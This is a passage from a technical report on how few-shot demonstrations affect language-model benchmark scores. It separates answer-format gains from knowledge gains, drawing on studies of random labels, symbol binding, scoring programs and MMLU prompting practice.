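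*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found signs that evidence accumulates inside the model. The researchers copied a model's internal state at a single token of a prompt with examples into a prompt without any. States taken after more examples restored more of the few-shot accuracy. But in two of 14 simple tasks, both involving counting, the state taken after 32 examples restored less than half of that accuracy, although adding examples to an ordinary prompt kept raising accuracy.

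On real exam questions, examples can have a much smaller effect than the worked case suggests. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) measured how often instruction-tuned models replied with an allowed option label on *MMLU-Pro*. Three examples raised the share only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant. A model that adjusted its odds 18-fold per example would have had little trouble with the labels after three. Most models gave numeric labels almost perfectly but struggled with letters or Roman numerals, even with examples.

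A more basic objection is that language models may not follow Bayes' rule. A Bayesian reasoner can't expect its own beliefs to move in a particular direction. In the worked case, the model should expect an example ending in a letter with probability 0.22 (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05). If it sees one, its belief in the letter reading rises to 0.82; otherwise, the belief falls to about 0.03. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, these two values average 0.2, the model's starting belief. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a study from the same year showing that language models violate this requirement, known as the martingale property. Examples may still act as evidence in a looser sense, but then the exact curve above is only an illustration.

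*In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports another apparent difficulty. Six models classified items after seeing eight examples that all had the same label, which was the wrong one for the test items. Accuracy was 12% or less, against 51 to 86% when the labels were shuffled. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight examples had that label and 0% when all eight did. The researchers suggest that the model's belief crosses a threshold and doesn't update smoothly. Bayes' rule could produce the same drop, though, because a single different label rules out the reading "always give this answer", so that reading is possible only when all eight labels match. This explanation doesn't account for the steady fall in accuracy before that point, as more labels matched.

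A rival theory treats an example as a small training step. In *What Makes In-context Learning Effective for Mathematical Reasoning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), one example reduces the error on a test question if

*a* × *G* > *d* × (*s* + *c*)

Here *G* is large when the model does badly on the test question, *d* is the distance between the model's internal representations of the example and the question, and *s* is small when the model solves the example reliably. The number *a* depends on the model, and *c* depends on both the model and the question. The result depends on a simplified version of attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier parts of its input.

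In this theory the effects of several examples add up, so the first one has no special role. This is the main disagreement with the Bayesian account, in which each example adds less once the task is clear. The theory does allow for examples that hurt. On two sets of math problems, one example made Llama 3 8B, ChatGPT and GPT-4 fail on 1.8% to 35% of the problems they had solved without it.

### Random answers in the examples

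If examples only show which task to do, they should work almost as well with wrong answers. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the answer in every example with one drawn at random from the possible answers. They tested six models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, with two ways of scoring. One compares the probability of each answer given the question, and the other the probability of the question given each answer. Their summary counts each pairing of model and scoring method separately, for a total of "12 models". The 26 datasets included ten multiple-choice ones, such as ARC, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. They tested GPT-3 and one other large model on only six of the 26.

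With 16 examples in the prompt, replacing the examples' answers with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks. Min and colleagues also tested examples in which every answer was wrong. On multiple choice, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the gain it got from correct examples. MetaICL, a small model with extra training on prompts full of examples, kept all of its gain.

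They then altered other parts of the examples, on five classification and four multiple-choice datasets:

- With random news sentences in place of the questions, most setups lost 3 to 16 points. GPT-J, in one of its two scoring setups, ended up below its zero-shot score on multiple choice.
- With random English words in place of the answers, models lost 5 to 16 points under the first way of scoring and almost nothing under the second.
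- With only the questions or only the answers, the examples did about as well as no examples, or worse.

These multiple-choice tests used the cloze format. An example read "What creates a valley?" followed by the text of one of its options, which were feet, rock, water and sand. The prompt never listed all the options, so even a wrong answer showed what kind of answer was expected. Min and colleagues give the same explanation for why the random words lowered accuracy. A lettered exam prompt already lists the options, so its examples add less of this information. A random letter in an MMLU example would also leave the layout and labels intact, but these results don't show how much it would lower accuracy.

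These experiments also don't measure the gain from the first example, because the smallest number of examples tested was four. Accuracy hardly rose beyond eight examples, whether their answers were correct or random.

### Classification tasks where the labels matter

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) challenged this result on 17 classification datasets. On one set of hate speech posts, GPT-J's accuracy was up to 80 points higher when all the example labels were right than when all were wrong. On average, accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong, or about 30 points from all right to all wrong.

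The study also proposed a measure of how much of the gain depends on the labels:

(*A*correct − *A*random) / (*A*correct − *A*none)

The three accuracies are those with correct labels, with random labels and with no examples. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 58% with correct labels and 56% with random labels, the ratio is 2/8, so a quarter of the gain depends on correct labels and three quarters remains with random labels.

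The two teams disagree partly because they averaged over different tasks. The datasets on which labels hardly mattered were mostly ones where the model barely beat guessing even with correct labels, so wrong labels couldn't lower its accuracy much. Some of the sensitivity may also come from how often each label appears in the prompt. If most posts in a dataset aren't hate speech, random labels change those proportions, which models tend to copy. When the researchers balanced the labels on such datasets, sensitivity remained, at 0.19 for one model and 0.31 for GPT-J.

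Larger models follow the labels in the prompt more closely. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, swapped the labels so that every positive review in the prompt was labeled "negative" and every negative review "positive". A model that followed the examples perfectly would then get every test question wrong. Small models changed their answers little. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had learned the swapped rule. The original GPT-3 fell only to about the level of guessing. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that swapped labels usually lowered accuracy in the open LLaMA and Falcon models too, and *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that small models can't be made to follow swapped labels.

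Instruction tuning made models less likely to follow the swapped labels. PaLM, a family of Google models, scored as low as 31% with swapped labels, while its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never scored below chance. Wei and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthened the meanings the models already attached to the labels more than it improved their learning from examples. This could be one reason tuned models gain so little from demonstrations on exams.

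Swapped labels in sentiment classification follow a rule that applies to the next review, whereas a wrong exam answer about the Sun gives no rule for answering a question about planets, except perhaps that the answers in this text are wrong. A model can detect that pattern only if it can identify the right answers. This would fit the greater sensitivity of large models, though none of these studies tested this explanation on exam questions.

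### Recognizing a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, argue that both sides had part of the answer because examples do two separate things. In task recognition, the model works out from the questions and the set of labels which familiar task it faces, and then relies on what it learned in training. In task learning, it picks up a new rule from the pairing of questions and labels. They separated the two with three kinds of prompt:

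- Correct labels, which allow both.
- Random labels, which allow only recognition.
- Correct pairings under meaningless labels such as 0 and 1, with no description of the task. These require learning, because the labels have no meaning of their own.

They ran GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets. With random labels, accuracy was above guessing but stayed flat as models grew and as examples were added. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. With meaningless labels, small models improved little as examples were added, while large ones kept improving. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models scored as well as they did with correct labels.

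If examples only helped a model recognize the task, accuracy would jump and then level off as more were added. Accuracy that keeps rising suggests that the model is learning from the examples, at least if the model is large. On that reading, quick task recognition does not explain GPT-3's result on OpenBookQA, where most of the gain came from examples after the first.

Pan and colleagues left out multiple-choice datasets because meaningless labels are hard to apply to them. The letters A to D are already nearly meaningless, since each stands for something different in every question. Examples can't teach a fixed rule from questions to letters, because no such rule exists, but a model can learn symbol binding, the matching of letters to options.

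The two abilities may also interfere with each other. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tracked both during the training of base models and found that they competed, and that models gained less from examples when the competition was stronger.

### Later tests with wrong examples

Research since 2025 has mostly confirmed that the effect of wrong answers in the examples depends on the task. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) repeated the random-label experiment with 4 to 32 examples, including on questions that models answer from stored knowledge and on questions about a supplied text. For questions about a supplied text, more examples helped only when most of their answers were right. *MIR-Bench* (2025), by contrast, tested 15 models that had to infer a pattern from 64 or more examples. Accuracy held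 up well even when some of the examples were wrong, presumably because the correct ones still showed the pattern.

*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) separately measured the two harms of a wrong label, which removes correct evidence and adds evidence for a wrong answer. On a classification task with examples similar to the test item, relabeling examples wrongly lowered accuracy by 13.1 points more than deleting them. Wrong labels that all named the same wrong class lowered accuracy by 13.2 points more than wrong labels spread over several classes. The researchers advise dropping examples with doubtful labels.

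None of these later studies altered the answers in MMLU's own five examples per subject. The ten multiple-choice datasets that Min and colleagues tested are more like an exam than most of the later tests, but their experiments used older models and the cloze format.

### Examples from another subject

Another way to test what examples contribute is to take them from a different subject. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave text-davinci-002 examples with written-out reasoning for questions from CommonsenseQA, which has five-option questions about everyday life. They then tested it on AQUA-RAT, which has five-option algebra problems, and MultiArith, which has arithmetic problems with numerical answers.

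| Test | No examples | CommonsenseQA examples | Examples from the same kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQUA-RAT (options) | 22.4 | 31.9 | 39.0 |
| MultiArith (numbers) | 17.7 | 27.0 | 88.2 |

Kojima and colleagues conclude that examples from another subject help much more when the answer format matches. However, everyday questions used as examples raised accuracy by almost the same amount on AQUA-RAT, where the format matched, as on MultiArith, where it didn't (9.5 and 9.3 percentage points). The two results differ only when measured as a share of the gain from suitable examples, at 57% on AQUA-RAT and 13% on MultiArith. This is a weaker result than their wording suggests, partly because suitable examples helped so little on AQUA-RAT. Comparing two test sets also can't separate the effect of answer format from other differences between them, such as how hard the problems are.

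The same paper has stronger evidence for task location. Adding the words "Let's think step by step", with no examples, raised the MultiArith score from 17.7% to 78.7%, although five words can't teach arithmetic. Two examples without reasoning raised the score to 33.7%, and eight raised it to 33.8%, so the last six added almost nothing.

### What a surviving gain proves

Suppose again that a model scores 50% with no examples, 58% with correct ones and 56% with random answers. The model still gets six of the eight points, and those six can't come from facts stated in the examples' answers, which were mostly wrong. They aren't necessarily format gain, though, because the examples still show the subject, level and style of the questions, any of which might help a model choose better answers. When Min and colleagues replaced the questions in their examples with random news sentences but kept the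 general layout, most models lost several points, so something in the content of the questions was helping.

The two-point drop is also hard to interpret. It may reflect the benefit of correct answers, the harm from wrong ones, or both. Deleting the answers would not isolate their effect, because it also removes the layout. A more direct experiment would use correctly answered examples from a different subject and separately measure how often the model's replies were readable.

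### When an example supplies a missing fact

An example can in principle supply knowledge that the model lacks. In the astronomy prompt from the beginning, a demonstration showing that Mercury is the planet closest to the Sun could help with the question about the shortest year, if the model knows that closer planets take less time to orbit.

MMLU's fixed examples can't raise accuracy much by helping with particular test questions. There are five examples for each of 57 subjects, or 285 in all, and 14,079 test questions. Even if every example gave the model the answer to one test question on which it would otherwise have guessed, the gain would be 285 × 0.75 / 14,079, or 1.5 points, since guessing would have got a quarter of those questions right. The first example in each subject would account for 0.3 points. GPT-3 gained 6.2 points on MMLU from five examples, so most of that gain must have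 another source.

When examples are chosen for their similarity to the test question, one of them may be nearly the same question. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) points out that a new text can be classified without a language model, by giving it the most common label among the most similar labeled examples. The study therefore uses that method as a baseline. Without this baseline, a higher score from similar examples may show only that the collection of examples covers the test well.

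In an extreme case, *Towards an Efficient, Customizable, and Accessible AI Tutor* (2025) put the correct letter into MMLU prompts for three very small models, which still scored only between 75 and 96%. When the prompts also included two textbook passages, the scores fell to between 27 and 73%. A fact in the prompt helps only if the model picks it out from the surrounding text, and a set of five examples adds to that text.

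Missing facts could explain more errors in some subjects than in others. In *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (2025), five small models answered each question five times. They got between 21 and 32% of the MMLU law questions wrong every time, compared with about 6% of a set of math problems. An example that only shows the task is unlikely to correct such failures. One more fact would not correct all of them either. On a medical question about toxic megacolon, all five models kept choosing one of two tests that doctors are specifically warned against.

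## Measurements that separate answer format from knowledge

A tester who keeps a model's written replies can often work out how much of an accuracy gain comes from answer format, without changing the examples.

### Readable replies and right answers

When a program reads answers out of the model's text and counts every unreadable reply as wrong, accuracy is the product of two rates:

accuracy = readable-answer rate × accuracy on readable answers

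Suppose a model given no examples gives readable replies to 80% of the questions and gets 60% of those right. Given one example, it gives readable replies to 98% and gets 61% of those right.

- No examples: 0.80 × 0.60 = 48.0%
- One example: 0.98 × 0.61 = 59.8%

The example raises measured accuracy by 11.8 points. The share of readable replies rises from 0.80 to 0.98, which adds (0.98 − 0.80) × 0.60 = 0.108, or 10.8 points. Accuracy on readable replies rises from 0.60 to 0.61, which adds 0.98 × (0.61 − 0.60) ≈ 0.010, or 1.0 point. Calculating the gain from better answers first, using the original 0.80 share of readable replies, would attribute 0.8 points to better answers and 11.0 to readability, a difference too small to matter here.

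This split assumes that the model's unreadable replies would have been right as often as its readable ones, which is doubtful because a model may ramble most on the questions it can't answer. Suppose only 30% of the unreadable replies contained the right answer. The 18 extra readable replies per 100 questions would then account for 5.4 points of the gain, and the other 6.4 would come from better answers. The two rates are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires checking the unreadable replies by hand.

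*Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested a tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model on an extraction task, not a multiple-choice test. The model read 300 US accident reports and listed events, hazards, consequences and so on in a strict data format. A program could parse 71 of the 300 outputs when the model saw no examples and 256 when it saw one, an unusually large increase. F1 rose from 3.7% to 30.8%. If the newly parseable outputs had been no better than the old ones, F1 could have risen at most 3.6-fold (256/71). It rose eightfold, so the average parseable output must also have improved. An example also shows the model what counts as a hazard and how finely to divide a story into events. Four examples, chosen for their similarity to the report, raised F1 only to 32.3%.

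The readable-answer rate also depends partly on the program that reads the replies. Dwivedi and Soni's first program failed on most of one model's replies. The scoring method matters too, even when a reply is readable. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) tested 13 models on questions about X-ray and scan reports, including some questions the reports don't answer. Examples with answerable questions raised the average score slightly, partly because models answered more often and partly because they picked out better text. Answering more often accounted for 64% of the gain under a score that counts shared words, while better text accounted for 73% under a score that compares medical content.

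### Probability lost to other wordings

Probability scoring in the cloze format also mixes answer form with knowledge, because of the surface form competition that Holtzman and colleagues illustrated with the whirlpool bath. Changing only the wording of an option can change a model's answer. When prompted for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 scores "USA" above "Canada" but "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

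The choice of scoring rule can change accuracy substantially, which shows how much answer format affects the measurement. On OpenBookQA, with no examples, the largest GPT-3 model scored 33.2% by raw probability and 43.8% by average probability per token. It scored 58.0% when Holtzman and colleagues divided each option's probability by its probability without the question. That 25-point range is more than three times the 7.8 points that Brown and colleagues gained on the same benchmark by adding 100 examples. But the division doesn't always help. On HellaSwag it gave 53.5%, against 77.2% for the average per token.

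A higher score after a correction doesn't prove that other wordings were the problem. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, looked for a direct measure and used the probability mass on answer choices:

mass = Σ *P*(option | prompt), summed over the listed options

Whatever is missing from 1 is the most that other wordings can have taken. They can't have changed the model's answer if

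1 − mass < *P*(top option) − *P*(second option)

Suppose the model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. Their combined mass is 0.90, which leaves 0.10 for all other text. Even if all of that went to synonyms of "puddle", the total for puddles would be 0.45, still less than 0.55. If the two options had 0.30 and 0.25 instead, 0.45 would be left for other text. That is far more than the 0.05 gap between the options, so counting synonyms could change the answer.

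Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on MMLU, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA with 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 examples. Three were base models (GPT-3 curie, GPT-3 davinci and Meta's OPT 30B), and three had further training (FLAN-T5 XXL, davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003). Each prompt contained the question alone, the question with the options in a sentence, or the question with lettered options.

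With lettered options and a single example, the mass came close to 100% for every model, but accuracy did not always rise with it. Curie and OPT 30B scored best with the question alone, where their mass was lowest, and showing them the options lowered their accuracy. Across the MMLU conditions, the rank correlation between mass and accuracy was −0.84 for both of these models, 1.00 for FLAN-T5 and 0.98 for text-davinci-003. (A rank correlation is 1 when two quantities always rise together and −1 when one always falls as the other rises.) Adding more examples raised the mass further, while accuracy stayed roughly flat in all six models.

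In a zero-shot comparison, showing the models MMLU's options without the question raised the average mass from 0 to 67%, while accuracy differed by only 6 points. Adding the question raised the mass by another 3 points and accuracy by 12. The models got the answer format from the options but needed the question to choose an answer.

A first example can produce nearly all of the improvement in answer format without raising accuracy. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* shows the same effect in a newer model, Olmo 7B Instruct. With three examples, the model put almost all of its probability on the letter it chose. Without examples, its probability was far more spread out, but its accuracy was similar. This shift doesn't raise the score when a program compares only the probabilities of the four letters, but it may let a program that reads the model's text find an answer where it previously found none.

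Wiegreffe and colleagues advised testers to hide the options from base models, but that advice now looks outdated. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models of 0.6 to 24 billion parameters, about half of them base models. Zero-shot accuracy on MMLU averaged 63.6% in the lettered format and 40.1% in the cloze format, which hides the options. The developers of the open model OLMo 2 ran MMLU only in the lettered format, because all the relevant models scored much higher with it (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025).

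### Linking an option to its letter

A model that puts all its probability on the letters can still find the right option but choose the wrong letter. To measure symbol binding, Robinson and colleagues asked each question with its options in every possible order (24 orders for four options). A question's score is the share of orders in which the model picks the option it picks most often overall. A model that picks Mercury in 18 of the 24 orders scores 0.75, whether or not Mercury is correct. A model that always answers A scores 0.25, because each option comes first in a quarter of the orders.

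On 100 OpenBookQA questions, several models scored near 0.25 for consistency, including GPT-2 and a small tuned version of GPT-3. The large tuned version and Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on program code, were much more consistent. Examples raised every model's score, and GPT-3's was among those that rose most.

Binding can make a large difference to accuracy. With five examples on OpenBookQA, GPT-3 scored 41.4% in the lettered format and 57.4% under the best cloze rule. Codex, a version of GPT-3 with extra training on Python files, scored 83.0% and 65.6%. The extra training added about 42 points in the lettered format and 8 in the cloze format, and it is unlikely to have taught the model much elementary science. Robinson and colleagues suggest that code gives practice in binding, since programs constantly refer to things by a key or a position.

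Ghinea, Corbeanu and Dumitran (2025), in *RoBiologyDataChoiceQA*, tested models on Romanian biology questions from school competitions and medical school entrance exams. Examples brought no substantial gain, and some models got worse. With examples in the prompt, some models strongly favored particular answer letters, which weren't necessarily the letters in the examples, so copying can't be the whole explanation.

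Suppose a model would score 60%, but an example makes it answer D on a tenth of the questions regardless of their content. It scores about 25% on those questions, which lowers its overall score by 0.1 × (60 − 25) = 3.5 points. That drop would cancel a real gain of the same size and make the shot curve look flat. Dikaios and colleagues found a related effect in sentence-pair labels. On MNLI, the labels predicted by Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 matched the true proportions better with no examples than with any single example.

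In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that the bias survived training on multiple-choice questions, and they trace it mainly to weak binding. The bias shrank when they trained the model on the text of the options as well as on the letters.

Whether binding counts as format or as ability depends on the purpose of the test. If a model settles on Mercury but gives the wrong letter for it, an example that corrects the letter produces format gain by this report's definition, because the model's choice of answer has not changed. But binding is also a skill that models acquire in training. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* tested saved versions of Olmo 7B on its color questions, where the prompt itself states the needed fact. The version from 80,000 training steps was near chance, and the version from 100,000 steps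 was nearly perfect. Every prompt contained three examples, so examples alone did not give the earlier version the skill. Binding is probably best described as an ability separate from knowledge of history or medicine, and a lettered exam score mixes the two. Testers can separate them by running the color questions alongside the exam. A model that passes the color questions but fails the exam lacks knowledge or reasoning.

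### One model scored in two formats

Lee and colleagues' appendix makes it possible to see how far an example's effect depends on the format. They scored every model in both formats with 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 examples and averaged over five random draws. Accuracies for three cases, in percent:

| Model and benchmark | Format | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B base, HellaSwag | lettered | 25.2 | 74.6 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
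| Mistral Small 24B base, HellaSwag | cloze | 81.0 | 81.1 | 81.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B base, CommonsenseQA | lettered | 70.8 | 81.5 | 81.6 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B base, CommonsenseQA | cloze | 47.2 | 68.9 | 71.5 | 73.5 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B base, ARC Easy | lettered | 67.4 | 49.9 | 47.1 | 46.0 | 37.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B base, ARC Easy | cloze | 55.0 | 61.1 | 65.9 | 68.8 | 70.0 |

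On HellaSwag, one example added 49 points in the lettered format and 0.1 in the cloze format. The model could already recognize the right ending, so nearly all of the 49 points must be format gain. The zero-shot prompt listed four endings and closed with "Completion:" without asking for a letter. Seven of the first dozen models in the appendix scored between 25.1% and 25.3% with that prompt, which is what a model gets by giving the same letter almost every time.

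The reverse happened with the small Llama model. One example lowered its accuracy by 17 points in the lettered format and raised it by 6 in the cloze format. The example is unlikely to have reduced the model's knowledge of school science, since accuracy rose in the cloze format. It probably interfered with the choice of letter, and each further example interfered more.

These are also among the few MMLU results that separate the first example from later ones. Lee and colleagues drew the examples at random from MMLU's validation questions instead of using the customary five per subject. The table gives the gain from the first example and from the next nine, in points:

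| Model | Lettered: first | Lettered: next nine | Cloze: first | Cloze: next nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | −8.1 | −1.9 | +0.5 | +3.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, tuned | −0.7 | +2.3 | −0.1 | +2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | +0.4 | +0.3 | +2.0 | +3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | +0.9 | +2.3 | +1.0 | +2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | +0.9 | +1.3 | +2.7 | +4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | +2.0 | +1.8 | +2.2 | +5.6 |
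| Mistral 7B, base | +1.9 | +1.7 | +2.2 | +4.4 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.2 | +3.6 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, base | +3.2 | +2.8 | +3.5 | +5.0 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, tuned | +6.1 | +4.1 | +2.8 | +5.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B, base | +2.0 | +0.9 | +5.4 | +5.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B, tuned | +1.5 | +0.5 | +5.1 | +6.1 |

In the lettered format, the first example added more than the next nine together in seven of the twelve models, though several of those margins are tiny. In the cloze format, the next nine added more in every model. A cloze prompt never lists the options, so the model has more left to learn from later examples. The gains in the lettered format are small. Only Mistral Nemo gained more than about 2 points from its first example, and some of the other models still score far below MMLU's ceiling.

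Gu and colleagues' rule of keeping the better of the two formats would remove most of the spurious gain. On HellaSwag, it reduces Mistral Small's gain from 49 points to 0.1. On CommonsenseQA, where the lettered format scores higher with and without examples, the model keeps its full 10.7-point gain from the first example, so the rule can't identify the cause of that gain.

### Reading the same replies twice

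Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, developed a cleaner way of isolating format gain, although the study concerns training, not demonstrations. It looks at reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems, here mostly mathematics, and a program rewards correct answers. Developers often report that such training also improves a model's scores on MMLU, *MMLU-Pro* and ARC. Lyu scored the same written replies twice. One reading used programs copied from public code. The other used a single fixed program that accepts an answer wherever the model states it. The format gain is what remains after subtracting one gain from the other:

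format gain = gain by the public program − gain by the fixed program

Across four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, each a base model and its trained successor, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 points with the fixed program, which is 82% smaller.

The cause was where the models wrote their answers. Asked an ARC question about a runner's average speed, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model put the letter B in a box, using a mathematical typesetting command. Both answers were right, but two of the public programs look only for the box, so they counted only the trained model's answer. Among replies where the fixed program found an answer, 27% of the base models' contained a box, against 58% of the trained models'.

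On one pair's 500 ARC questions, the reported gain ran from large to negative, although every program read the same text:

| Program | Where it looks | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|
| Two public programs | the box only | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed program | the box, or an answer stated in the text | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math's program | the box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

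The fixed program also makes mistakes. Here it missed answers that the base model had written on a separate line, so 9.8 overstates the improvement. It counts a question as wrong when it finds no answer, because otherwise it could raise measured accuracy by skipping hard questions. It found an answer in 87% of the base models' replies and 88% of the trained models', so a difference in how often it finds answers can't explain its results.

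Lyu also had language models read a sample of the replies without seeing the answer key. Based on their readings, 77% of the reported gain was format gain. In about a tenth of the replies, the language models found an answer where the fixed program had found none. Those answers were right more often for the trained models, which makes the simple product of two rates inaccurate here.

The result depends on the models. For a pair of models with 32 billion parameters and a different training recipe, format gain was only 2% of the total. That base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked to.

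Demonstrations pose the same problem, and the same method would work for them. A tester can store a model's replies with no examples and with one, then run both sets through the original program and a corrected one. Cheng and colleagues did a simple version of this when they repaired the GSM8K scores, which removed the apparent benefit of examples for the stronger models. Rereading stored replies takes almost no compute because the model doesn't have to run again. Most published results of the kind Lyu studied allow this, since 13 of 17 such results in a survey of 18 releases came from programs that read the model's text.

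### What one example restores in a damaged model

One example can also bring back answers that a model seems to have lost. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) pruned Qwen3 8B by setting half of its weights to zero to reduce the compute needed to run it. They then asked it questions about short passages in several languages, with and without answer options.

The analysis included only questions that the intact model had answered correctly both by writing the answer and by choosing it from a list. On 28% of these, the pruned model could no longer write the answer but still chose it from a list. Pruning had usually not removed the answer from the model. In these cases, the first token of the correct answer typically ranked third or fourth among the possible next tokens, so a model that always writes the highest-ranked token would never produce it.

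One solved example in the same language closed much of the gap between the intact and pruned models when both had to write the answer themselves. These are the gaps in percentage points, on 200 questions per language:

| Language | No examples | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 23.5 | 5.5 |
| Russian | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Arabic | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Bengali | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| Telugu | 5.5 | 1.0 |

Since one unrelated question and answer can't restore deleted knowledge of a passage, the pruned model must have kept most of what it needed. Wen and colleagues caution that the example may have made the expected style of answer clearer, and one of their cases supports that. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century". The marking program rejected the second answer, which is true but less exact. An example that ends in a precise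 date or name could fix that kind of error without making any answer easier to recall. The Bengali results, where most of the gap remained, are harder to explain this way.

### A test that would separate the two

The parts of a decisive experiment already exist, but none of the studies above puts them all together. Lee and colleagues come closest, with two formats, five draws of examples and a one-shot condition, but their zero-shot prompts never ask for a letter and they did not try wrong labels. A fuller test on MMLU would use four lettered prompts for each question:

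1. the question and its options, with nothing else;
2. the same, with a sentence asking for one letter from A to D;
3. the first prompt with one solved example;
4. the first prompt with the same example and a wrong letter.

The tester would score each prompt both by the probabilities of the four letters and by a fixed program that reads the model's text. They would also run the first and third prompts in the cloze format. The examples should come from several random draws, with each letter correct equally often, so that a bias toward one letter isn't mistaken for an effect of the examples.

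The second prompt, a plain request for a letter, matters most. Suppose the scores from the model's text are 48.0, 57.0, 59.8 and 59.0. The request then recovers 9.0 of the 11.8 points that the example adds, and those 9.0 points can't come from anything in the example. Replacing the example's right letter with a wrong one lowers the score by 0.8 points, less than Min and colleagues usually saw with random answers. At most, the remaining 2.8 points might reflect better choices. If the letter probabilities show no gain, even those points probably come from answers that are easier to read.

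Measuring a remainder that small precisely takes many questions. Suppose that, on 1,000 questions, 90 answers change from wrong to right between the second and third prompts and 62 change from right to wrong. By the earlier formula for paired scores, the 95% interval for the gain is 0.4 to 5.2 points. With the same rates of change on all 14,079 MMLU test questions, the interval is 2.2 to 3.4 points.

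Pairing also lets the tester check why the model first missed each question that it got right with the example. If the first reply contained Mercury but the scoring program failed to detect it, the change was one of format. If the reply gave Mercury with the letter D, the model had failed to match the option to its letter. If it gave Venus, the model had chosen a wrong answer, and either the example or luck led it to the right one. Wen and colleagues sorted their questions in a similar way, by whether the model could still write the answer, choose it, or do neither. This sorting works only if the model writes out the option as well as its letter, and asking for both is itself a small change of format.

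Higher accuracy in the cloze format could reflect better choices among the answers, or only better prediction of how the benchmark words them. Measuring the total probability on the answer choices would help distinguish the two. If a gain remained after every other check, testing with an example from a different subject, as suggested earlier, would show whether the gain came from the example's subject.

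## Observed practice: example counts in published scores

MMLU comes with five solved questions per subject, and most testers use them. Gu and colleagues think this ready-made prompt makes MMLU scores easier to reproduce than scores on many other tests. ARC and HellaSwag have no such set, so testers choose how many examples to use. Hugging Face's ranking of open models used 25 examples for ARC-Challenge, 10 for HellaSwag and 5 for WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank test. HELM, Stanford's evaluation project, used none for HellaSwag.

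Evaluation software uses these counts too, but not consistently. The test names in NVIDIA's *lm-evaluation-harness*, a catalogue of ready-made tests, often include the count: 25 for ARC-Challenge, 7 for CommonsenseQA and 5 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The sample ARC-Challenge settings in NVIDIA's *LM Harness Evaluation Type* also use 25. EleutherAI's program, which Hugging Face ran to produce its ranking, lets the tester choose the count. The sample command in LM Evaluation Harness' *CLI Reference* sets it to 5 for both parts of ARC.

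Scores with the same benchmark name and example count can come from different tests. Meta published a 25-shot ARC-Challenge score of 78.6% for Llama 3 8B using the lettered format, while Hugging Face's ranking gave the same model 60.2% with 25 examples using the cloze format.

### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Developers often test instruction-tuned models with no examples on older benchmarks. Bari, Alnumay and colleagues (2024) did so on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in *ALLaM*, a report on a family of Arabic and English models. On MMLU-Pro, they gave tuned models five examples with written-out reasoning. On MixEval, they gave base models five examples and tuned models none, so a comparison between the two would mix example counts.

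Bari and colleagues print the number of examples above each column of results, which many reports don't. Even so, their ARC-Challenge score for the tuned Llama 3 70B, 64.3%, is surprisingly far below the 93.7% that Gu and colleagues measured for the base version with five examples. The number of examples probably explains little of that gap. Bari and colleagues most likely used the cloze format, since Gu and colleagues' cloze score for the base model was only 69.0%.

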